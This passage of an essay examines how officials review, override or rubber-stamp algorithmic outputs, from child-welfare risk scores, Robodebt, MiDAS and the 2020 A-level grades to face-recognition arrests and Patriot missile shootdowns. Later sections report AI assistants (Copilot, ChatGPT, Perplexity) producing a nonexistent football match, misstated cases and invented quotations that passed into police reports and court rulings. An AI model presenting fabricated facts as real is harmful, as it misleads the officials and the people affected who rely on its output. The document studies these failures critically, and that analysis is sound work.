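Staff at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline make more than 80 decisions a day about which reports to investigate (Allegheny County, 2024). Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances of another report and of the child's removal from home. If the removal score for any child in the report is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it. The investigator who takes the case never sees the score.

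For a while, some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, as if a family had no record of a certain kind. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were wrong enough to add or remove the "mandatory" label. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the software should have displayed and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

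This is encouraging evidence from real cases. The staff could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the same records that the software had misread. They may not have noticed anything odd about the score itself. A worker who reads the records, reaches a view and gives the score little attention will also "correct" its errors. That still protects families, but the worker benefits less from the correct scores. A "wrong" score here means one that differed from the model's intended output, so it could still have been right about the child.

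Officials can also correct errors selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to accept a mistake that made the recommendation too lenient for a violent offence, but to discount one that made it too harsh.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the Allegheny hotline, found that staff who had made these decisions before the tool arrived departed from its scores more than newer staff did and were far more likely to order an investigation. But it found no evidence that the experienced staff were better at compensating for the faulty scores.

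### What caseworkers say when they see the number

Records of decisions can't show what officials were thinking. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. The teams reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, discussed what to do, and only then looked at the score, if they had been randomly assigned to see it.

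When the score matched what the team had decided, the team moved on. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite, you're good." Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team's decision.

Teams found mid-range scores useless. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team responded to an 8 with "eh?". For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children whom the authorities later removed from home. This ranged from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have agreed on a percentage that justified an investigation, but none did.

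Extreme scores got more attention, but when one conflicted with the team's view, the caseworkers usually explained why the software must be wrong. They closed one case that scored 19 because the family's troubles were "from the past" and colleagues had already investigated them. Only two scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a decision, and both times the team moved towards intervening.

Many of the explanations were reasonable. The score did leave out the new allegation, so it couldn't reflect a fresh injury or a recent divorce. Other explanations were guesses. Caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model didn't use them, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. More seriously, they looked for faults only when the score differed from their own judgement. This selective adherence can protect a team's mistakes as well as its good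 judgements.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the teams' decisions. But they studied 207 reports from one county, recorded soon after the tool was introduced, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A score can also be useful even when there are few reversals. In the Colorado trial that found fewer injury admissions, the score seems to have helped teams think about the rest of the evidence, and a count of reversals would not measure that.

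Larger studies also find small effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to choose a gentler assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time. The result depends heavily on statistical adjustment, because morning teams took up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, a gap in the opposite direction to the estimated effect, and the county's older records didn't show which reports had gone to which session. Vaithianathan also works at the research centre that helped to develop the Douglas County tool.

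Eiermann (2024) found that, across 121 counties in eight states, using risk tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. That could mean fewer mistaken findings against parents or more missed abuse.

### Systems in which officials almost always agreed

In some European systems, officials almost never changed the software's results. From 2014, Polish job centres used a profile to sort unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. The research group AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that staff changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective.

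Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The auditing organisation Eticas found in 2022 that officers kept the software's risk level about 95% of the time. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which they thought it was too high. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to assess how likely prisoners are to be violent or to reoffend, and officials there have said that staff disagree with it about 3% of the time.

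Police in London often rejected their facial recognition software's suggestions, but most of the people they stopped were still the wrong person. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) describe watching officers decide whether people in a crowd matched faces on a watchlist. Officers dismissed 16 of the software's 42 alerts and judged the other 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and 14 of the 22 whom officers stopped were the wrong person.

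| System | Share of outputs officials rejected | What has happened since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polish job-centre profiles | Under 1% | Poland abolished the system in 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against it |
| VioGén, Spain | About 5%, only upwards | A revised version replaced it in 2025 |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | About 3% | Still in use when Eticas audited it in 2024 |
| Face recognition, London trials | 38% | Now in routine use, with far fewer false alerts |

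The London force reported 10 false alerts among roughly 2,000 in the year to September 2025. An officer who believed every alert would now be right more than 99% of the time, so the task is quite different from the one Fussey and Murray observed. False alerts may also be harder to notice because they are rare.

### Why some officials depart from the score

In the Polish, Spanish and Catalan systems, officials enter much of the information themselves, usually after interviewing someone. When the answer to a question is unclear, a police officer who thinks a woman is in danger can choose the answer that raises her score, and then has no need to override it. In Allegheny and Douglas counties, the software took its data from government databases, so staff could disagree only after seeing the score. This difference alone may explain part of the gap in override rates.

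Officials also need other information to check the output against. The Allegheny staff had the caller's account, which the software lacked. The London officers had only a face on a screen and a similar face in the street, and being good at police work probably doesn't make anyone good at comparing strangers' faces. The Polish staff met the people they were profiling, so they must have had some extra information, but they had little time to use it.

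The time available affects how officials use scores, but it isn't the only factor. The Douglas County teams had several members and 12 minutes, which they mostly used to reach their own view before looking at the score. London officers had to decide before the person walked away, yet they still rejected over a third of the alerts, so haste doesn't always lead officials to agree with the system.

Having to justify an override probably discourages some people, but the Allegheny staff went against wrong scores even when they had to persuade a supervisor. The consequences an official faces for an override may matter more. A judge has a secure job and high status, and nobody is surprised when judges disagree with a recommendation. A job-centre worker who fears a supervisor's reaction has good reason not to override the profile. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse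 its decision to close a case "because of the score".

Blame can also push officials to agree with high scores more than with low ones. A team that closes a case with a score of 19 will have to explain itself in public if the child dies. If it investigates a family with a score of 2 and finds nothing, the family suffers but few others will hear about it. The two reversals in Douglas County fit this pattern, but two cases are very weak evidence.

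The systems differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from the records which difference matters most. The most plausible reading is that departing from a score is useful when officials have independent evidence and a secure right to act on it. Extra time helps if they spend it collecting that evidence.

### What an override rate can't show

Managers and critics both like override rates because they are easy to count. A low rate looks like rubber-stamping, and a high one looks like independence or, to a manager who trusts the software, like obstinacy. The same rate can come from very different work. Suppose that software handles 1,000 claims in each of three invented offices and gets 50 wrong in each:

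| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Errors after review | 20 | 96 | 50 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but A's staff have removed most of the errors and B's have nearly doubled them. Changing 50 claims at random would have worked about as well as B's overrides. Office C's claimants are better off than B's, even though C's staff never open a file.

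Accurate software needs few overrides, so even the Polish rate would be about right if the software had erred on only one profile in 200. It is hard to believe the profiles were that accurate, since they were based on a short questionnaire. But this doubt comes from what we know about profiling, not from the override rate.

Officials may also agree with a recommendation because they would have made the same decision without it. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation nearly as often when the judge hadn't seen it as when the judge had. An agency that has never hidden the recommendations from its officials can't tell how much of their agreement the software caused.

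When a tool gives a score but no recommendation, there is no clear override rate. If a team closes a case with a score of 12, someone has to decide whether that counts as disagreement, and the override rate will depend on the cutoff they choose.

An agency can still use overrides to decide what to investigate. A sudden fall in the override rate after managers raise caseloads suggests that staff have stopped reading files. If one caseworker overrides 20% of outputs and a colleague with similar claims overrides 1%, at least one of them is probably making mistakes, and an audit of both caseworkers' claims could show which. The agency could also hide the output in a small random share of cases to compare what staff decide with and without it.

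### Choosing whom to examine

Some software only selects which people officials will examine, without recommending a decision. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department says staff will make all the decisions.

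DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that reviewers examined over a million claims between 2022 and March 2025. It gives a staffing target of 5,930 full-time posts, some of them at an outside contractor. Millions more claimants will face a review in the coming years, according to Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson's *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026).

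Being selected for review can harm a claimant even if the reviewer changes nothing, whether a person or a model made the selection. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), one claimant describes repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

The department has to choose which claims to review somehow. It already uses a model to assess requests for advance payments, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* argues that demanding evidence from every applicant would burden all the honest ones. A model that finds incorrect claims more reliably than random selection would spare many people a pointless review. But reviewers never see the claims that the model passes over, so they can't provide the safeguard that "staff make all decisions" suggests.

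Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 claims, of which 500 are incorrect. The model selects 2,000 claims from the first group and 500 from the second for review, and within each group it does no better than chance. Reviewers then find 100 incorrect claims in the first group and 25 in the second, and they also review 1,900 honest people in the first group and 475 in the second. Even if the reviewers judge every claim correctly, people in the first group are four times as likely to face an unnecessary review. If the department then trained a new model on these results and counted unreviewed claims as correct, that model would predict four times as many errors in the first group.

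The share of reviews that find an error would reveal this, since it is 5% in both groups. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the department for roughly this kind of data: how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion investigators upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. In a reply recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department gave none of these figures and said it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true even if a model picks claims for review, because a review comes before any fraud investigation.

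To find out what the model misses, the department would need to review a random sample of all claims as well as the ones the model picks. It could publish how often each kind of review finds an error, broken down by group. Besides deciding the outcome of a review, staff need the power to call it off before it starts when the file shows that someone checked the claim recently or that the claimant is at risk.

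## Cases in which software replaced officials' judgement

When a model selects a claim for review, an official at least looks at the file. In Australia, Michigan, England and South Africa, governments let software make the decision, and officials never considered many of the cases. None of the four systems used modern AI. They compared records, averaged incomes and sorted pupils into grades, so it is fairly easy to see what went wrong.

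### Australia's averaged incomes

Australians on working-age benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had a record only of what employers had paid them over the year. When the two records disagreed, staff at the Department of Human Services used to investigate the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. They could ask an employer for payslips before deciding whether somebody owed money.

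From July 2015, a scheme later known as Robodebt automated most of this work. The department asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply fortnightly figures, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt. By late 2016 the department was sending up to 20,000 letters a week.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she should have received A$450 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a false debt of A$5,850, although every figure in her records is correct.

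An expert who reported to the later Royal Commission, a public inquiry, explained on the Austaxpolicy site that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year, so it fails for people with irregular work, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the department to the individual, who had to prove they had not been overpaid, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. According to Mortgage Business, a trade publication, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people.

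Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases and that several oversight bodies held inquiries. But each tribunal decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the department continued to pursue the rest. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

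A 2020 settlement over Australia's Robodebt scheme was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2023 the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its software also accused people of fraud. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that the agency introduced MiDAS, a US$47 million system, in 2013 and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Those investigators would have had to consider whether a claimant had lied or just made a mistake, but MiDAS did not distinguish between the two.

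The system looked for discrepancies in claims from the previous six years. It spread people's quarterly earnings evenly over every week in the quarter, so somebody who had truthfully reported a week without work could appear to have lied. It also lacked some paper records, and the agency had damaged other data while transferring it from the old system.

MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many people had stopped claiming years earlier and had no reason to check their accounts, and the agency didn't write, phone or email to tell them about the questionnaire. If they didn't answer, MiDAS automatically found them guilty of fraud. Most learned of this only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency demanded penalties of up to four times the benefits, and took the money from wages and tax refunds. It left more than 90%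 of calls to its helpline unanswered.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused over 40,000 people in this way. When officials later re-examined about 22,000 of the findings, 93% were wrong. By 2014, administrative judges had seen how weak the evidence was, but Gilman cites reports that agency managers complained about the most critical judges and that the judges' superiors then pressured them. The agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015 after federal pressure, press coverage and a class action. A 2017 state law required human involvement in fraud decisions, and the state refunded US$20.8 million. One lawsuit was not settled until 2024, for US$20 million, and another settlement, of US$55 million, was awaiting final approval in 2025.

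According to the state's completed review, about 85% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, Robert Charette reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Even when staff had played a part, 44% of some 22,600 findings were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human review.

### A grade based on the school's past

In spring 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's A-level exams, which largely determine university places in England. Instead of having examiners mark each pupil's work as usual, the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were much more generous overall than the previous year's results, so Ofqual used a statistical model to bring them into line.

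For larger classes, the model did not use teachers' grades. It started with the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

In an invented example, a school has 20 pupils taking history. In recent years, 5% of its history pupils got an A, 20% a B, 40% a C, 25% a D and 10% an E. Nobody got an A*, the highest grade. If this year's class has similar earlier exam results to past classes, the model assigns one A, four Bs, eight Cs, five Ds and two Es. Two pupils are outstanding, and their teacher expects both to get an A*. The model gives the first an A and the second a B. Their own strong earlier results don't help them much, because the model adjusts grades based on the earlier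 results of the whole class.

In classes of five or fewer, the model used the teachers' grades, because past results predict grades poorly for so few pupils. Small classes are more common in private schools, so their pupils were more likely to keep their teachers' generous estimates.

The results came out on 13 August. About 39% of the grades, or some 280,000, were lower than the teachers' estimates. Many of those estimates were too high, so the number of mistaken grades was probably smaller, but nobody can know what it was because the pupils never sat the exams.

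A teacher could have spotted the second history pupil's grade immediately, but teachers didn't see the grades until the process was almost over. Pupils couldn't appeal against their teachers' ranking, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. A committee of MPs had warned about unfairness in July, and Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days before the English results. After four days of protests, the government let pupils keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The proportion of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, so pupils from other years also had reason to complain. No court ruled on whether the model was lawful.

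### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic. The grant now pays 370 rand (about US$23) a month to about 8 million adults. People applying for other means-tested grants can get help from staff at an office of the social security agency, SASSA. People have had to apply for this grant online since April 2022, and software checks their means each month. The government never gave this work to officials, so the software didn't really replace an existing team.

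In January 2025 the High Court found much of this system unconstitutional. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the judge, Twala (2025), identified faults in both of the system's main checks. The first check looks for applicants in government databases, such as those for unemployment insurance and student aid. These databases may list people long after their payments have stopped, and both sides accepted that they were unreliable.

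The second check uses bank data on how much money applicants received that month, and counts every deposit as income. If a man sends his unemployed sister 900 rand to buy medicine for their mother, her deposits exceed the limit of 624 rand and she loses her grant for that month. SASSA had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports.

She could appeal to a human tribunal, but the regulations barred evidence that wasn't in her original application, so the tribunal couldn't consider the receipt for the medicine. The government conceded in court that this appeal process was too narrow.

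It isn't clear how many people the checks wrongly excluded. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million, but the judge didn't adopt a figure. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley blames the new digital process for a drastic fall in successful applications. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the approval rate stayed at about 69%. The government also lowered the income limit at that time. Online-only applications may have deterred people, but these figures don't suggest that the software began rejecting a larger share of applicants.

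Twala ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and struck down the rules authorising the database and bank checks. Twala also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal, and concluded that the government had kept using the checks partly to save money.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer argued that replacing automation with human intervention for the 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The court had not ruled by 25 November, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

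The lawyer has a point about checking everyone, since 15 million six-minute checks a month would take 1.5 million hours, or about 10,000 full-time staff working 150 hours each. But officials could concentrate on people who dispute a refusal, rather than interview everyone or leave every decision to software. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners' lawyer told the court there are a million appeals a month and 99% fail. Six minutes for each appeal would require about 670 staff, though complicated appeals would take longer and a better appeals process might attract more of them.

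### What a reviewer could have stopped

Each system had several faults, and a reviewer could have dealt with only some of them.

| | Rule | Data | Hearing | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Assumed steady earnings all year | Annual totals mostly right, but no fortnightly detail | People had to disprove the debt | Far too few to investigate every letter |
| MiDAS | Averaged earnings and treated silence as fraud | Missing and damaged records | Questionnaires went to unused accounts | Most fraud investigators laid off |
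| 2020 grades | Tied pupils to their school's past results | Nothing on this year's exam performance | Only schools could appeal, on narrow grounds | Teachers available, but their grades often ignored |
| South African grant | Counted any deposit as income | Outdated databases | No new evidence on appeal | Too few to check everyone monthly |

In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Royal Commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop", but human review would have helped only if officials had checked the evidence behind each debt. An official who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved the A$5,850 debt, because the sum was correct under an unlawful rule. The official would have needed to ask for payslips and cancel the debt if there weren't any, which would have meant doing the old investigation again.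 With 20,000 letters a week, the department would have had to hire thousands of investigators or send far fewer letters.

The South African tribunal already had people reviewing outputs, but it could not receive the facts that would have changed those outputs. Correcting the definition of income would help many more people than adding reviewers who had to apply the old definition.

MiDAS is the strongest case for having an official decide, because fraud depends on intent and no database records whether somebody meant to lie. An investigator who phoned claimants would have cleared many of them. Elyounes (2021), also titled *Computer Says No*, compares MiDAS with a Dutch system that collected and analysed data for human fraud examiners. Elyounes recommends restricting the Michigan software to parts of the investigation, but also blames poor technical design and the political setting. The separate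 Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that keeping officials in charge doesn't guarantee that they will catch wrongful accusations of fraud.

Reviewers would have faced a harder conflict with the exam grades. Each teacher could have made a good argument for raising a particular pupil's grade, but if every teacher had succeeded, the national results would have been as generous as the teachers' original estimates, which is roughly what happened after the reversal. Reviewers can make exceptions to a rule, but they can't fix the rule that way when nearly everyone has good reason to be exempt.

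Reviewers might still have exposed these faults early. If 85% of fraud findings are wrong, an agency can discover a serious problem by thoroughly investigating only about twenty of them. Michigan could have done this before it sent any demands. The state would also have needed managers willing to stop, since both Michigan's judges and Australia's tribunal members reported the problem and their governments carried on for a year or more.

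### A benefit that parents needn't apply for

Governments automate many decisions without scandal. Norway, for example, pays a monthly benefit for each child. When a child is born there, the hospital reports the birth to the national population register, and in most cases the welfare agency, NAV, starts paying without an application. An official who examined each case would mostly be confirming that the child was born and lives with its parents.

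Several things make this safe. The rule depends on a few facts, and income isn't one of them. Those facts come from a register that the state keeps up to date for many other purposes, whereas SASSA's databases often listed payments that had ended. New parents can tell that something has gone wrong if the money doesn't arrive, and NAV can then correct the mistake by paying what it owes.

The software also doesn't have to handle every case. Parents in less straightforward situations, such as some who have recently moved to Norway, have to apply, and staff can consider their circumstances. This resembles the earlier proposal to grant clear claims automatically and leave doubtful ones to officials. Its weakness is that the families who still have to apply may include those who find forms hardest, so NAV also needs to look for parents who are missing out.

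The same register would be a less safe basis for taking money back. If a family appears to have left Norway, the payments may have been wrong, but the parents may only have been away for a few months, or the register may have the wrong date. NAV can pause future payments while it asks the family. Before NAV demands repayment, an official should establish when the family left and give the parents a chance to reply.

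## Cases in which officials stayed in charge and errors passed

Requiring an official to decide protects people only if that official looks for the facts. Detectives, benefits staff, judges and soldiers have all had the final say over a machine's output and let its errors take effect.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who had been driving home from work outside the city at the time of the theft. Williams sued with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, whose *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes what happened between the theft and the arrest. It gives only Williams's side, but Detroit's police chief at the time also called the detective's work "sloppy".

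1. **The search.** The security video was dark, and the thief wore a hat and never faced the camera. Police ran a still from it through face recognition anyway. The software returned Williams's expired driving-licence photo, though not his current one, with a warning that the result was only a lead.
2. **The line-up.** The detective, Donald Bussa, couldn't get anyone who had been in the shop to look at photographs. He turned to a security consultant who had only watched the same video. Another detective told her that the software had found a match. She compared six photographs with a still from the video, while Bussa stood nearby, and picked Williams.
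3. **The warrant request.** Bussa wrote it that day. He reported a face-recognition "hit" and the consultant's choice, but not that she had never seen the thief in person. He also left out a number plate that police had connected to the suspected thief and that had no link to Williams.
4. **The supervisor.** None of Bussa's own supervisors was in the office, so a sergeant from the timekeeping department signed the request. The sergeant had no experience of investigations.
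5. **The prosecutor and the magistrate.** Both approved the request without receiving the video.

Williams spent about 30 hours in jail. By then the department had banned face recognition in non-violent theft cases, but nobody had applied the new rule to old ones.

In the line-up, the consultant only confirmed the resemblance that the software had already found, although this looked like a second piece of evidence. Bussa could have caught the error by checking where Williams was at the time of the theft.

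The sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate were much less able to catch the error because they had only Bussa's summary. They were like the caseworker whose summary omits the physiotherapist's note, except that here a person left out the information. A fourth reviewer with the same summary would probably have signed too.

Detroit settled the case in 2024 for $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and the resulting line-up. This rule is better than a general instruction to review matches carefully, because a supervisor can see at once whether a request contains any other evidence.

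### More wrongful arrests

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* counted fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine by March. The count of fourteen is already out of date because it doesn't include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky is described below.

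Yu and Wessler report that in at least seven of the cases, police went straight from a face match to a line-up, as in Detroit. Some of the people arrested were visibly different from the suspect. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, shows how police can receive a face-recognition program's guess without being told that it came from software. Somebody had used false identities to withdraw money from banks in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in the first county that the name came from face-recognition software. Police in the other two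 heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives themselves compared the photographs and thought they looked alike. None of them checked whether she could have been in Maryland. She had never been there, and she spent six months in jail.

Robert Dillon's case is worse if his allegations are true. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant, although he lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant knew that a search of number-plate records suggested Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the day of the incident, but didn't mention this in the application.

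Courts have begun to treat such arrests as possible constitutional violations. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against a detective who had arrested him for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge's view that police may not arrest people on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to think that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial. His department already had a written policy that a face match was only a lead, so such a policy isn't enough to prevent these arrests.

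### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police made a different kind of mistake before Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The force gave a written risk report to the local safety advisory group, which brings together public bodies to advise on big events. Maccabi's supporters were then barred from the match. A senior officer told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that away fans are rarely barred.

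The report mentioned an earlier match in Britain between Maccabi and West Ham, but no such match had taken place. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that a member of the force told inspectors the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told both the inspectors and the committee that the force had not used AI for the report, but he later corrected this.

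Whoever ran the search could have caught the error in a minute by looking at West Ham's fixtures. Later readers would have had less reason to check, because once the claim was in a police report, a member of the advisory group would have assumed it came from police records.

The false match was one item in a case that rested mainly on disorder in Amsterdam a year earlier, so the fans might well have been barred without it. Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports the inspectorate's finding that confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that supports existing beliefs, had influenced the force's recommendation. That would help explain why nobody checked a claim that supported the ban. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers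 and a staff member.

### Dutch families under suspicion

The Dutch tax authority pays a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not being a Dutch citizen as a sign of risk, and that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

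An official who opened one of these files therefore knew only that something was supposed to be wrong with it. The official asked the parents for more documents and often found a fault, such as a missing signature or a contribution the parents couldn't prove they had paid. Under the authority's interpretation of the law, a small gap could cost parents the whole year's benefit. Parents who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000.

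Later reviewers could have stopped this. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but managers didn't follow her advice. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

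The model caused only part of the harm. The authority also pursued many parents because it suspected their childminding agency, and it applied the harsh rule to families however they had come to its attention. But staff found it hard to question the model's selections, because any paperwork error they found seemed to prove the model right. If staff had examined a random sample of other families just as strictly, they would probably have found many of the same small errors.

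### Rulings that nobody had checked

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced through the use of AI. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix misstated the results of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

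Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of his chambers (a judge's office and staff). Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said their courts had issued drafts before their chambers' usual review, which would have included checking the citations.

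If so, the check existed and the drafts bypassed it. This is more likely to happen when a draft looks finished, whereas it would have been clear from an intern's rough notes that work remained. Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI with a written policy. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft and requires staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The printed copies seem the more useful reform, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and a missing printout is easy to notice.

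Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors within weeks. They knew the record and had a strong interest in finding mistakes. A benefit claimant who receives a refusal based on an invented document usually has no lawyer to catch the error.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

Soldiers may have no time to look anything up. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A crew supervised the Patriot software, which tracked objects on radar, classified them and recommended or launched attacks.

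On 23 March 2003, the software of a US Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a radar-seeking missile. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. It also found that the software's definition of a radar-seeking missile was too broad for the threats Iraq posed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to headquarters, where others had a wider view of the airspace. They fired, and both airmen died.

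Ten days later, the software in Patriot units mistook an American Hornet fighter jet for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former soldier and defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered launchers to be made ready, and that a battery in automatic mode then fired by itself. The pilot was killed. The last human decision was to ready the launchers, and those who made it may not have realised that this would cause the battery to fire.

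Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Crews relied on them because a real ballistic missile can arrive before a crew has finished discussing it, but aircraft and ballistic missiles call for different amounts of caution. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control. The operators who shot down the Tornado already had the formal power to hold fire, and a working link to headquarters would have done more to protect its crew.

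### Twenty seconds for a target

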